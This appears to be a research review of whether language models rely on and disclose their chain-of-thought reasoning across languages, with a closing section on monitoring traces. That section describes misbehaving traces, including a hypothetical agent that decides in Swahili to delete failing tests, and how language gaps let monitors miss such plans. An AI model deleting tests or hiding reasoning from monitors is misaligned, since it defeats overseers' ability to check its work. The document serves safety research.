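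Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to look for hidden information in the wording of a trace. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the answer should stay the same unless it depended on such information. Resck and colleagues treat paraphrasing as a form of corruption, because their paraphrases altered the text a lot and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did.

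If the answer stays the same after researchers cut a trace short, the model may have ignored the trace, or the trace may have already stated the answer before the cut. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept reasoning.

A model may also detect a planted error because the error conflicts with correct working earlier in the trace. That model uses more of its trace than one that copies the error, but it scores as relying on the trace less.

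### Planted errors in mathematics problems

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on the 250 grade-school problems of MGSM in 11 languages. They had prefilled the traces, so most were in the same language as the problem. The table shows how often each model's answer was the wrong number that the researchers had planted:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
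| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 44% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. This fits the larger distilled models well. The 14B and 32B models repeated the planted number less often in English than in any of the other ten languages, and Chinese was the only language in which the 70B model repeated it less often than in English. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B repeated it more often in English than in six of the other languages. The planted errors lowered that model's accuracy by 71 percentage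 points in English, more than in any other language.

The gap seems to widen as models get larger. Among the three distilled Qwen models in the table, the English rate falls from 56% to 26% to 12%, while the Thai rate stays close to 60%. Larger models apparently get better at rejecting a wrong last line in English but not in Thai. The amount of training text doesn't explain this pattern well, since the 32B model repeated the planted number more often in Chinese, a high-resource language, than in Telugu.

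When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of the trace, the 32B model lost 27% of its accuracy in English, 25% in Thai, 16% in Chinese and 43% in Swahili. If the model depended on its trace much less in English than in Thai or Chinese, it should have lost less accuracy in English. The planted-error result may therefore have more to do with how well the model checks its trace than with how much it relies on it. The model could be using its trace in English too, but be better in English at detecting that the last line contradicts the rest.

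The comparison also changes the language of the prompt and the language of the trace together, because a Thai trace always follows a Thai prompt. Zhao and colleagues' method of exchanging traces between languages could separate the two effects. If the model copied the error from a Thai trace even after an English prompt, the language of the trace would be the cause.

#### Qwen3 and memorised answers

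The Qwen3 models repeated the planted number at most 10% of the time in every language except Telugu, where the rate reached 20% for the 32B model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training data included the test problems and that the models had learned the answers from it.

Memorised answers are hard to reconcile with the other tests, although they would explain why the planted number had so little effect. A model that had memorised the answers should have stayed accurate when part of the trace was removed. In English, Qwen3-14B lost 79% of its accuracy without the last third of the trace, and 57% without the first third, even though the end of the trace, where the result usually appears, was still there.

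Perhaps an incomplete trace makes the Qwen3 models restart the problem or fail to give their answer in the required format, which would count as a wrong answer. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones would help settle this. Until then, the Qwen3 results are weak evidence of how much these models rely on their traces.

#### Weak baselines

A model can't lose much accuracy in a language where it has little to begin with. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 5% of the Swahili problems with its traces intact. Planted errors lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points in Swahili and 74 in English, but the smaller drop doesn't show that it ignores Swahili traces. Relative losses are a fairer comparison, at 58% in Swahili and 87% in English, but the Swahili figure represents only about seven problems.

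In Telugu, removing the first third of the trace even raised the 32B model's accuracy by 36 points. The reported changes imply a starting accuracy of about 18%, although the paper's table of accuracies gives 45%. One likely reason for the gain is that many of the original Telugu traces hit the 8,192-token limit before reaching an answer, whereas the test makes the model answer after researchers cut the trace. If so, the baseline partly measures whether the model finishes within the limit.

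The share of answers that repeat the planted number is less affected by this problem, because it doesn't subtract one accuracy from another. It is probably the better of the two measures for low-resource languages, though it tests only the last line.

### Answers reached without the full trace

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, it depends less on its trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, from the same research group, looks at how early in the trace each answer becomes available. The researchers cut each MGSM trace at every tenth of its length, closed it, and made the model give a number immediately.

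With no trace at all, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved roughly 20% of the problems on the first attempt in several high-resource languages, including English, French and Chinese. The paper calls this latent reasoning, meaning that the model works out the answer in its internal computations and not in text. To measure it, the researchers combine two quantities at each cut-off point r, which runs from 0 (no trace) to 1 (the full trace):

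latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here a(r) is accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that already appear in the visible part of the trace. Suppose that, halfway through, the model gets 60% of problems right, and the answer already appears in the visible part for a fifth of those. That point contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The score is the average contribution over the whole trace.

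The 7B model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili, and the 32B model scored 0.53 and 0.30. On the much harder AIME problems, no distilled model scored above 0.06 in any language. The researchers conclude that latent reasoning is stronger in high-resource languages and almost disappears on hard problems.

The effect of difficulty is clear, but the effect of language may be another result of weak baselines. A model that fails most Swahili problems even with a full trace can't score highly with a partial one. For the 32B model, accuracy averaged over all cut-off points was 0.75 in English, 0.70 in Chinese, 0.69 in Thai and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing these by the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report for full traces gives 0.78, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78. This check is rough, because the figures come from separate runs and may not count attempts in the same way, but it suggests that when the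 32B model can solve a problem, it reaches the answer about as early in Swahili as in English. This also fits the finding that cutting the trace hurt performance similarly in English and Thai.

#### Testing for memory

A correct answer without a trace could also come from memory. To check, the researchers took the MGSM problems that each model had solved with no trace in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong. A model that had memorised the old answer would tend to repeat it.

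Without a trace, the 32B model still produced the old answer for 32% of these problems in English, 28% in Chinese, 31% in Thai, 37% in Swahili and 47% in Japanese. These rates are upper limits on memorisation, since about 10% of the edits did not change the answer. Letting the model write a new trace lowered the English rate to 20%. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% of the English ones without a trace. The model therefore seems to remember some answers and calculate others.

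Memorization doesn't readily explain why the 32B model copies planted errors less often in English. By this test, the model has memorized about the same share of answers in English and Thai, but it copied the planted number five times as often in Thai. The test leaves out problems that the model can't solve without a trace, so it doesn't measure the share of all MGSM answers that the model has memorized in each language.

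### The Reliance Hypothesis

A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question, but it has to recall which religion a festival belongs to, and it can usually recall less in a language with little training text. Resck and colleagues base their Reliance Hypothesis on this difference. If a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer, reliance should rise as training text gets scarcer, but mainly on questions that test knowledge. Questions that have to be worked out should require the reasoning in every language.

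The test used 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, each in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The knowledge questions cover clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts. The reasoning questions cover formal logic, abstract algebra, and high-school and college mathematics.

The four models were Gemma-3-4B-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, none of which is a reasoning model with a separate thinking phase. The researchers prompted them to think step by step and prefilled the opening of the response in the language of the question. The answer was a single letter, so its language hardly matters, but the prompt and trace languages changed together. An output counted as valid if it contained some reasoning and an answer, so a trace that drifted into English after a Yoruba question would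 still count as Yoruba.

#### The measure and the slope

Most edits don't change which letter the model prefers, so Resck and colleagues measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability of the answer with the original trace, and z′ is its probability after the edit. If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, Δlog p is log 3, or about 1.1. If it falls from 99% to 98%, Δlog p is about 0.01. The measure depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 90% to 30% counts the same as one from 60% to 20%. A difference in probability would give a lower score to languages in which the model starts out less certain.

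To relate reliance to training text, the researchers averaged Δlog p for each combination of model, subject and language and fitted a straight line. The line allows for some models and subjects having higher reliance than others overall. Its slope is the change in reliance when a language has ten times as much text in CulturaX. A negative slope means that models rely more on their traces in languages with less text:

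| Edit to the trace | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replacing it with dots | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| One-word mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

CulturaX has about 10^12.45 tokens of English and 10^4.63 of Yoruba, a difference of 7.82 powers of ten. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the slope of 0.16 per power of ten predicts a gap in reliance of 0.16 × 7.82 = 1.25, which the paper rounds to 1.3. The observed gap was 1.2. A gap of 1.25 means that the mistake reduces the probability of the original answer by a factor about 3.5 (e^1.25) times larger in Yoruba than in English, on a geometric average.

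Each slope is based on thousands of outputs but only eight languages, so the researchers tested significance by assigning the eight amounts of text to the languages in all 40,320 possible orders and counting how often the slope was at least as extreme as the real one. For knowledge questions, the slope was significant for every edit except keeping the first third. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant for three of the four edits. Across all four edits and three ways of measuring the change, this difference had the predicted sign in 11 of 12 cases and was significant in seven.

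Cutting the trace is again the exception, because on reasoning questions it had a significantly larger effect in high-resource languages. Accounting for the longer traces in low-resource languages did not change this result.

The knowledge effect is easier to see when English and Yoruba are compared directly. Among the knowledge questions that a model validly answered in both languages, a one-word mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

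#### How often and how much

A model could rely more on its traces in Yoruba because edits affect more of its answers or because they affect each answer more strongly. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

reliance = rate × magnitude

The rate is the share of answers whose Δlog p exceeds 0.01, and the magnitude is the average Δlog p among those answers. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the rate rises from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba, while the magnitude shows no significant trend. If the magnitude were 4 in both languages, an affected answer would typically fall to about a fiftieth of its original probability, and reliance would be 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 in English and 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 in Yoruba. The gap of 1.24 would be close to the observed one, even though affected answers would not, on average, depend on the trace more strongly in Yoruba.

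On reasoning questions, edits also affected more answers in low-resource languages, but each effect was smaller. The two trends cancelled out, so the overall slope was almost zero. A flat slope therefore doesn't mean that the models used their traces the same way in every language.

The threshold is so low that a fall from 99% to 98% passes it, so the 35% is not the share of Yoruba answers that changed. On the questions about world religions, where reliance rose most steeply, one-word mistakes changed the chosen answer in 2% of English cases and about 10% of Yoruba cases.

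The low threshold may also make near-certain answers look independent of the trace. Suppose an edit divides the odds of the original answer by seven. An answer that starts at 99.99% falls only to 99.93%, which is too little to count, while one that starts at 95% falls to 73%. The models gave more than 99% probability to 93% of their English answers but only 63% of their Yoruba ones, so the same change in odds would count more often in Yoruba. But when the researchers compared only answers with similar starting probabilities, the slope for one-word mistakes hardly changed, from −0.16 to −0.14. Starting probabilities therefore can't explain most of the overall trend, though the researchers don't report the same check for the rate alone.

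#### Why confidence matters only between languages

If models follow their reasoning because they can't recall the answer, they should rely on it more where they are less confident. Comparing languages supports this for some measures of confidence. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the correlation between the average log-probability of a language's answers and its average reliance was −0.97. Controlling for the answer's probability removed 87% of the slope, and controlling for its log-probability removed 70%. The seven other confidence measures removed at most 5%.

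Within each language, the correlation between an answer's certainty and its sensitivity to edits disappears, averaging −0.01. Yoruba answers are on average less certain and more sensitive to edits than English ones, but unsure Yoruba answers are no more sensitive than confident ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears or reverses within them.

If something about a language lowers the model's confidence and raises its reliance on the trace for all questions, the averages will be correlated across languages even though confidence and reliance aren't correlated across individual answers. Resck and colleagues think this common cause is the model's limited knowledge in the language. But the model's grammar and the quality of the edits, among other things, also get worse as training text gets scarcer, and with only eight languages, any of these could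 produce a similar correlation. For two other edits, controlling for the answer's probability removed 125% and 141% of the slope, so the data separate the effect of confidence from that of the amount of training text poorly.

The missing link within languages also counts against the most natural form of the hypothesis. A model has presumably learned some facts in Yoruba and not others, so it should rely on its reasoning mainly for the ones it hasn't learned. The confidence measure may not detect this, because it is taken after the model writes its reasoning. By then, confidence could be close to certainty even if the model had learned nothing about the question beforehand.

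A better test would first ask the model to answer each question without reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, edits to the trace should affect the answer least on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and this should hold within every language.

Confidence also doesn't explain why the trend is stronger on knowledge questions. The researchers acknowledge that confidence rises with the amount of text at almost the same rate for both kinds of question.

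### How well the result holds up

The biggest weakness is the shortage of usable outputs in Yoruba. The models produced valid reasoning and an answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. Those Yoruba answers were right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The missing outputs are concentrated in two models. Aya gave valid outputs for 4% of the Yoruba questions, or about seven per subject, and Llama for 13%. The regression weights each model's average on each subject equally, whether it covers seven answers or 250.

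Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis without these two models. The slopes change a good deal:

| Edit to the trace | Knowledge slope, all models | Knowledge slope, Gemma and Qwen | Difference from reasoning, all models | Difference from reasoning, Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first third | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Replacing it with dots | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
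| One-word mistake | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

For one-word mistakes, the knowledge slope is still significant, but it predicts a gap of about 0.5 between English and Yoruba instead of 1.25. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is no longer significant, and it has the wrong sign for two of the four edits. This is a serious weakness because that difference is the hypothesis's central prediction.

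The results for the two remaining models also differ. On knowledge questions, Gemma's answers clearly depend more on the trace in languages with less text, with an average rank correlation of −0.51. In Qwen, which had the most valid Yoruba outputs of the four models, the correlation is 0.04.

Poor editing explains some of the original result. The model that inserted the one-word mistakes, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is not fluent in every language it edited. It made a single substitution, as instructed, in 67% of English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones, and it sometimes rewrote or cut off much of a Swahili trace. Larger edits naturally have larger effects. Comparing only edits of similar size halved the knowledge slope to −0.08, but it remained significant.

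The researchers gave more weight to the test that replaces the trace with dots, because it needs no second model. In that test, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant in 19 of 21 checks. But the slope for knowledge questions nearly disappears when Aya and Llama are excluded. Measured as a simple difference in probability, the slope changes less, from −0.014 with all four models to −0.012 without those two, but it wasn't significant even with all four.

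The choice of languages and questions adds further doubt. Six of the eight languages lie within 2.5 powers of ten of each other, so Swahili and Yoruba largely determine the slope. The questions are translated from an American test, and a model may know less about them in Yoruba because Yoruba texts discuss other subjects, not because it knows less in Yoruba overall. Questions written by Yoruba speakers about subjects that Yoruba texts do cover would help separate these explanations. Resck and colleagues compare knowledge and reasoning questions in the same language, which removes influences that affect both kinds equally, but not this one.

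The two studies' results on mathematics seem to conflict. The Reliance Hypothesis predicts little difference between languages when the answer has to be worked out, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B copied planted errors far more often outside English. Extending the hypothesis from recall to calculation could reconcile them. A strong model can solve grade-school problems partly without its trace, so these problems may be more like factual questions than like college mathematics. If so, the gap between English and Thai should shrink on problems too hard to solve without a trace. Planting errors in AIME traces in both languages would test this, if the model solves enough of the problems in Thai.

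The trend on factual questions may also not apply to current reasoning models, which are much larger than the four that Resck and colleagues tested and write far longer traces. A model that knows more facts in Yoruba would have less need to follow its reasoning in that language, so if the hypothesis is right, the gap between English and Yoruba should narrow as models improve. The planted-error results suggest the opposite, because among the distilled Qwen models, the largest had the widest gap between English and Thai.

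## Whether the trace reports what the model knows or used

Reliance tests, such as planting an error in the trace, can't show whether the trace discloses what shaped the answer. A 2026 study measured disclosure in English, French and Greek by comparing what models wrote about mathematics problems with a reading of their internal states. The two matched slightly more often outside English for most models, but less often for one. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, given how indirect the measure is.

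### Hints that the trace leaves out

A hint test checks whether the trace credits a planted hint that changed the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace can fail this test and still be faithful. They gave models English multiple-choice questions with one of three hints: a statement that a Stanford professor favours an answer, metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking it. In the three smaller models they tested, at least 80% of the traces for switched answers didn't credit the hint. For example, Gemma-3-4b-it switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 of 2,376 school science questions, and 1,181 of those traces failed the test.

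Many of the traces that failed still affected the answer. When the researchers replaced such traces with three dots, Qwen3-32B changed its answer in 47 of 65 cases on one set of questions with the black-squares hint. The effect varied widely, though, and on another set with the professor hint, Gemma changed none of its 83 answers.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. They compared the probability of the hinted answer in three conditions:

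direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written after the hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability with the original trace and no hint. Adding only the hint raises it to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Swapping in only the new trace raises it to 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant in all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the hint.

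This is good evidence that the model relied on its traces, but not that the traces disclosed what influenced its answers. That reliance makes the failure to disclose the hint more worrying, because the reader sees an argument for the answer but no sign of why the model argued for it. In one of the paper's examples, the model reaches the hinted answer in its trace by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. A monitor might notice that the argument is weak but would have no way to learn about the hint.

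Zaman and Srivastava think many omissions occur because a trace is too compressed to include everything. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would credit the hint. With the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% for Gemma at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two smaller models. With the other hints, it hardly rose.

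The rise for Gemma is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of crediting the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure may select favourable samples, but argue that the contrast between hints is evidence against this. But the same contrast would appear if models sometimes credited professors and almost never credited metadata, whatever the reason. A monitor usually has only one trace, so the single-trace rate matters most.

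They also admit that their automated judge was poor at detecting when a trace credited the hint. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 traces, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that it found 5 of the 16 traces that credited the hint and wrongly counted 9 others. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84 times. These errors make the omission rates uncertain, but the argument about reliance still holds, because restricting the reliance tests to traces without any of the hint's words changed the results little.

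Other detectors also give different results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three to the same 10,276 traces and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Using one detector for every language avoids some of this problem, but only if the detector works equally well in each.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Disclosure also covers whether a trace states what the model internally represents. A model might detect that a problem lacks necessary information and still write out a confident solution. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looks for such cases using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lack information or contain a contradiction. One variant gives a town 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". Claude Sonnet 5 translated the problems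 into French and Greek. The researchers checked 100 translations in each language and accepted 97 of the French and 95 of the Greek.

They assessed each response in two ways:

- A simple probe uses the model's activations at 20 points in the response to predict whether the problem is solvable.
- A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads the text and decides whether the model tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable.

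The faithfulness rate is the share of responses for which the probe and the judge agree. These are the rates over all problems and two kinds of prompt. French-Alpaca and Llama-Krikri are Llama models that other developers adapted to French and Greek:

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.2% | 61.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
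| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| French-Alpaca-8B | 47.3% | 49.8% | – |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 50.0% | – | 51.0% |

Five of the six models solved the most problems in English, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better in French. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that a model's strongest language gives better reasoning but not more trustworthy reports. The paper's title applies only to comparisons between languages within a single model, because the more capable Gemma and Qwen models had higher faithfulness rates than the Llama models.

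The difference between English and the other languages is statistically significant for only two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in opposite directions. The researchers note that Llama is the least multilingual of the four general models, which might explain the reversal, but four models are too few to test this. Results also vary for another kind of explanation, which identifies the input words that seem most important to a model. *ICE* (2026) tests whether those words really affect the model's output. It finds that the results depend on the combination of model, language and dataset, and does not rank languages.

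None of the models has a separate thinking phase, so the "trace" is the step-by-step working in the response. The prompt was in the same language as the working, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the working's language.

#### What the agreement rate measures

Nobody can label what a model believes, so the researchers trained the probe on whether each problem is actually solvable. A perfect probe would reproduce those labels, and the faithfulness rate would be the share of problems that the text classified correctly. A model that wrongly believed an unsolvable problem was solvable, and reported that belief, would count as unfaithful.

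With an ordinary prompt, both Qwen3 models recognised more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and wrongly rejected fewer solvable ones. Better verdicts in Greek would raise agreement with a probe trained on the truth. The probe was less accurate in Greek, which supports the researchers' interpretation because it suggests that the models didn't know more in that language. But the same knowledge could also be harder for the probe, a simple classifier, to detect in Greek.

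The probes have limited accuracy. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), an earlier study in English, reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen3-4B and only 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance. A probe this weak makes Llama's faithfulness rates, all close to 50%, hard to interpret. In the multilingual study, the AUROC was lower in Greek than in English by 0.038 for both Qwen3-4B and Gemma, and by 0.079 for Llama-Krikri, even though its developers had adapted that model to Greek.

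A less accurate probe can even raise the faithfulness rate. Suppose a model calls only 5% of unsolvable problems unsolvable, whatever the language, and the probe recognises 75% of them in English and 72% in Greek. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the text, the agreement rates are:

- English: 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 27.5%
- Greek: 0.05 × 0.72 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 30.2%

The model would seem more faithful in Greek because the probe made the same mistake as the text more often. On unsolvable problems with an ordinary prompt, Gemma's actual rates were 27.1% in English and 28.7% in Greek, so an error of this size could produce the whole difference.

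The probe also isn't independent of the text, because it reads activations from throughout the response, including some that may come after the model has written that something is contradictory. Xiros and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the verdict stated in the text. The two probes used different but overlapping directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.65.

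The judge is another possible source of error. It agreed with a human on 93 of 100 responses, but the sample included only about 33 responses per language, too few to reveal a difference of a few points in accuracy between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that AI judges give identical content higher scores in lower-resource languages, and Greek was among the three languages scored most generously in some of their tests. They studied ratings of quality and safety, not verdicts about solvability, so their result is a reason to check the judge's accuracy in Greek, not evidence that it was biased.

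Given these problems, the differences of one or two points for Gemma, Qwen3-30B and the two adapted models can't be treated as real. Llama's 4.6-point gap between English and Greek is larger but depends on a weak probe. Qwen3-4B's difference is the most likely to be real, partly because of how the model responded to another prompt.

#### Telling the model that a problem may be unsolvable

The other prompt asks the model to examine whether the problem is solvable and to say so if it isn't. The table shows how this changed the faithfulness rate on unsolvable problems:

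| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.1% → 76.2% | 25.3% → 79.1% | 28.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% → 77.3% | 53.2% → 81.5% | 53.5% → 83.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% → 79.6% | 52.4% → 81.9% | 50.6% → 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% → 51.0% | 37.4% → 51.4% | 30.5% → 52.3% |
| French-Alpaca-8B | 33.0% → 43.4% | 30.8% → 55.8% | – |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 37.5% → 41.3% | – | 27.3% → 55.6% |

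For Gemma and the Qwen models, the wording of the prompt matters far more than its language. With the ordinary prompt, Gemma's text disagreed with the probe on more than 70% of the unsolvable problems in each of the three languages, presumably because the model usually tried to solve problems that the probe classed as unsolvable. If the probe is roughly right, Gemma usually represented these problems internally as unsolvable without disclosing this in its text.

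The English study suggests that the prompt mainly changes what models write. For each unsolvable problem, Xiros and colleagues checked whether the new prompt reversed the prediction of the knowledge probe, the text probe or both. For Gemma, it reversed only the text probe's prediction in 34.6% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 6.6%. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, with no significant difference between the two rates (18.9% and 17.6%).

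Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report that the faithfulness rate rose least in English for all six models, but Qwen3-4B gained slightly less in French (28.3 points) than in English (28.9), and gained 29.7 in Greek. The Llama models show the largest differences between languages. Llama-Krikri gained 3.8 points in English and 28.3 in Greek, but it also rejected many more *solvable* problems in Greek, as French-Alpaca did in French. Their table covers only unsolvable problems, so a model that rejected everything would score well. These two models may have become more likely to say "unsolvable" in those languages without getting better at reporting what they know.

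Qwen3-4B's result is more convincing. With the new prompt, its Greek rate was 5.9 points higher than its English rate (p < 0.001). Most of its verdicts on these problems were presumably "unsolvable", so a less accurate Greek probe should lower agreement, not raise it. A biased judge could still explain the gap, and having people label a few hundred of the Greek responses would show whether it does.

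### Judging a trace by how it looks

Another way to study disclosure is to ask a judge whether a trace seems faithful, as Yazdani, España-Bonet and colleagues (2026) did in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks*. According to Resck and colleagues, the judge's ratings depended more on the dataset and model than on the prompt language. They also point out that such a judge can assess only whether the trace appears to support the answer, not whether the model used the trace. A fluent argument for a hinted answer could get a high rating even if it never mentions the hint. The Persian ratings therefore don't show whether the prompt language affects reliance or disclosure.

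*Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It has models classify emotions in Persian text and list the important words, then compares those lists with the words human annotators chose. A model could list the same words as the annotators but have based its decision on others.

An explanation can look better while matching what the model used less closely, or the reverse. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave two models inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and varied only the language of the explanation. The models chose a label, quoted words from the input as evidence, and then explained the choice in English or the input language. The researchers measured how much the quoted words overlapped with words people had marked, and how often masking the quoted words changed the label.

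When Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether one Hindi sentence follows from another, explaining its decisions in English instead of Hindi raised the overlap score from 0.42 to 0.47. But masking the words quoted in the explanation changed the label in 46% of cases with English explanations, compared with 72% with Hindi ones. In one example, the model quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella" when explaining in Hindi, and masking them changed the label. When explaining in English, it quoted only the rain, and masking it did not change the label. Masking had less effect with English explanations in all 24 combinations of model, task and language, and the difference was significant in 19.

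Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations are less faithful. Yet when they masked everything except the quoted words, the label also changed less often with English explanations, again in all 24 combinations. They think this suggests that the models were quoting neat summaries instead of the words they had used to choose the label. Both results would also appear if asking for an English explanation made the label less sensitive to any masking. Masking the same number of random words would test this.

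These explanations came after the label, so they are not reasoning traces and could not have influenced the decision. But keeping the input fixed and changing the explanation's language is a better design than translating both. The solvability study could do the same by giving a model an English problem and prefilling the working in Greek.

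## Monitoring traces with monitors that read only some languages

A monitor that reads English well and Swahili badly will catch a smaller share of unsafe traces than an English test suggests. How much smaller depends on how badly it reads Swahili and how often models write unsafe reasoning in Swahili. There is little good data on either. One of the few tests of safety classifiers on reasoning traces covers only English and Chinese prompts, and most of the other evidence comes from prompts and answers rather than traces.

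### The case for monitoring traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for automated monitors that flag suspicious interactions so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. Misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their traces, so a simple monitor is sometimes enough.

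The paper gives two reasons why traces may reveal misbehaviour. First, models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit is less dependable, because further training or a model's awareness of the monitor could change it.

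Neither reason implies that a model will reason in English. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to understand traces by default, because models learn from human text, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning could cause a drift away from "legible English". But a trace can be in ordinary human language, such as fluent Telugu, that the people and programs overseeing the model may be unable to read.

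The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also supports monitoring traces, as one of several layers of defence. It warns that monitors will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. A monitor has to read the answer as well as the trace, since Zhang and colleagues found unsafe answers after safe traces.

The brief recommends standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful traces are, but it does not discuss the language they are written in. It also advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". A language consistency reward conflicts with this advice because it shapes the trace for the reader's benefit, but it can also keep the trace in a language that the monitor reads.

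### From trace to alert

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Its trace has 200 sentences, and 199 of them are ordinary English reasoning about the code. In the remaining sentence, which is in Swahili, the agent decides to delete the tests that fail. A monitor built for several languages might process the trace in four steps:

1. A program identifies the language.
2. The monitor translates the trace into English or passes the original to a classifier that can read it.
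3. The classifier scores the text, and the monitor raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold.
4. A person reviews the alert.

The monitor could miss the agent's plan at the first step, identifying the trace's language. A program that assigns one language to the whole trace will label it English, so the monitor won't translate anything. Zhou and colleagues tried an ordinary language identifier on prompts that wrapped Hindi content in English, and it labelled 44% of them as English. Labelling each sentence separately could reveal the switch between languages, but it would also show many switches that didn't happen.

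Translating a trace can lose important details. If the translator turns "delete the failing tests" into "clear the failing tests", the plan could be mistaken for an attempt to fix the bugs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that machine translation often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety. For this reason, they wrote their test data directly in each language, though they didn't measure how much translation harms detection.

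A classifier that reads the original avoids translation errors but has to understand Swahili. If it doesn't, its score will be based on the 199 harmless sentences. Even if it detects the suspicious sentence, the score might fall below the threshold, because the developer chose that threshold using English traces.

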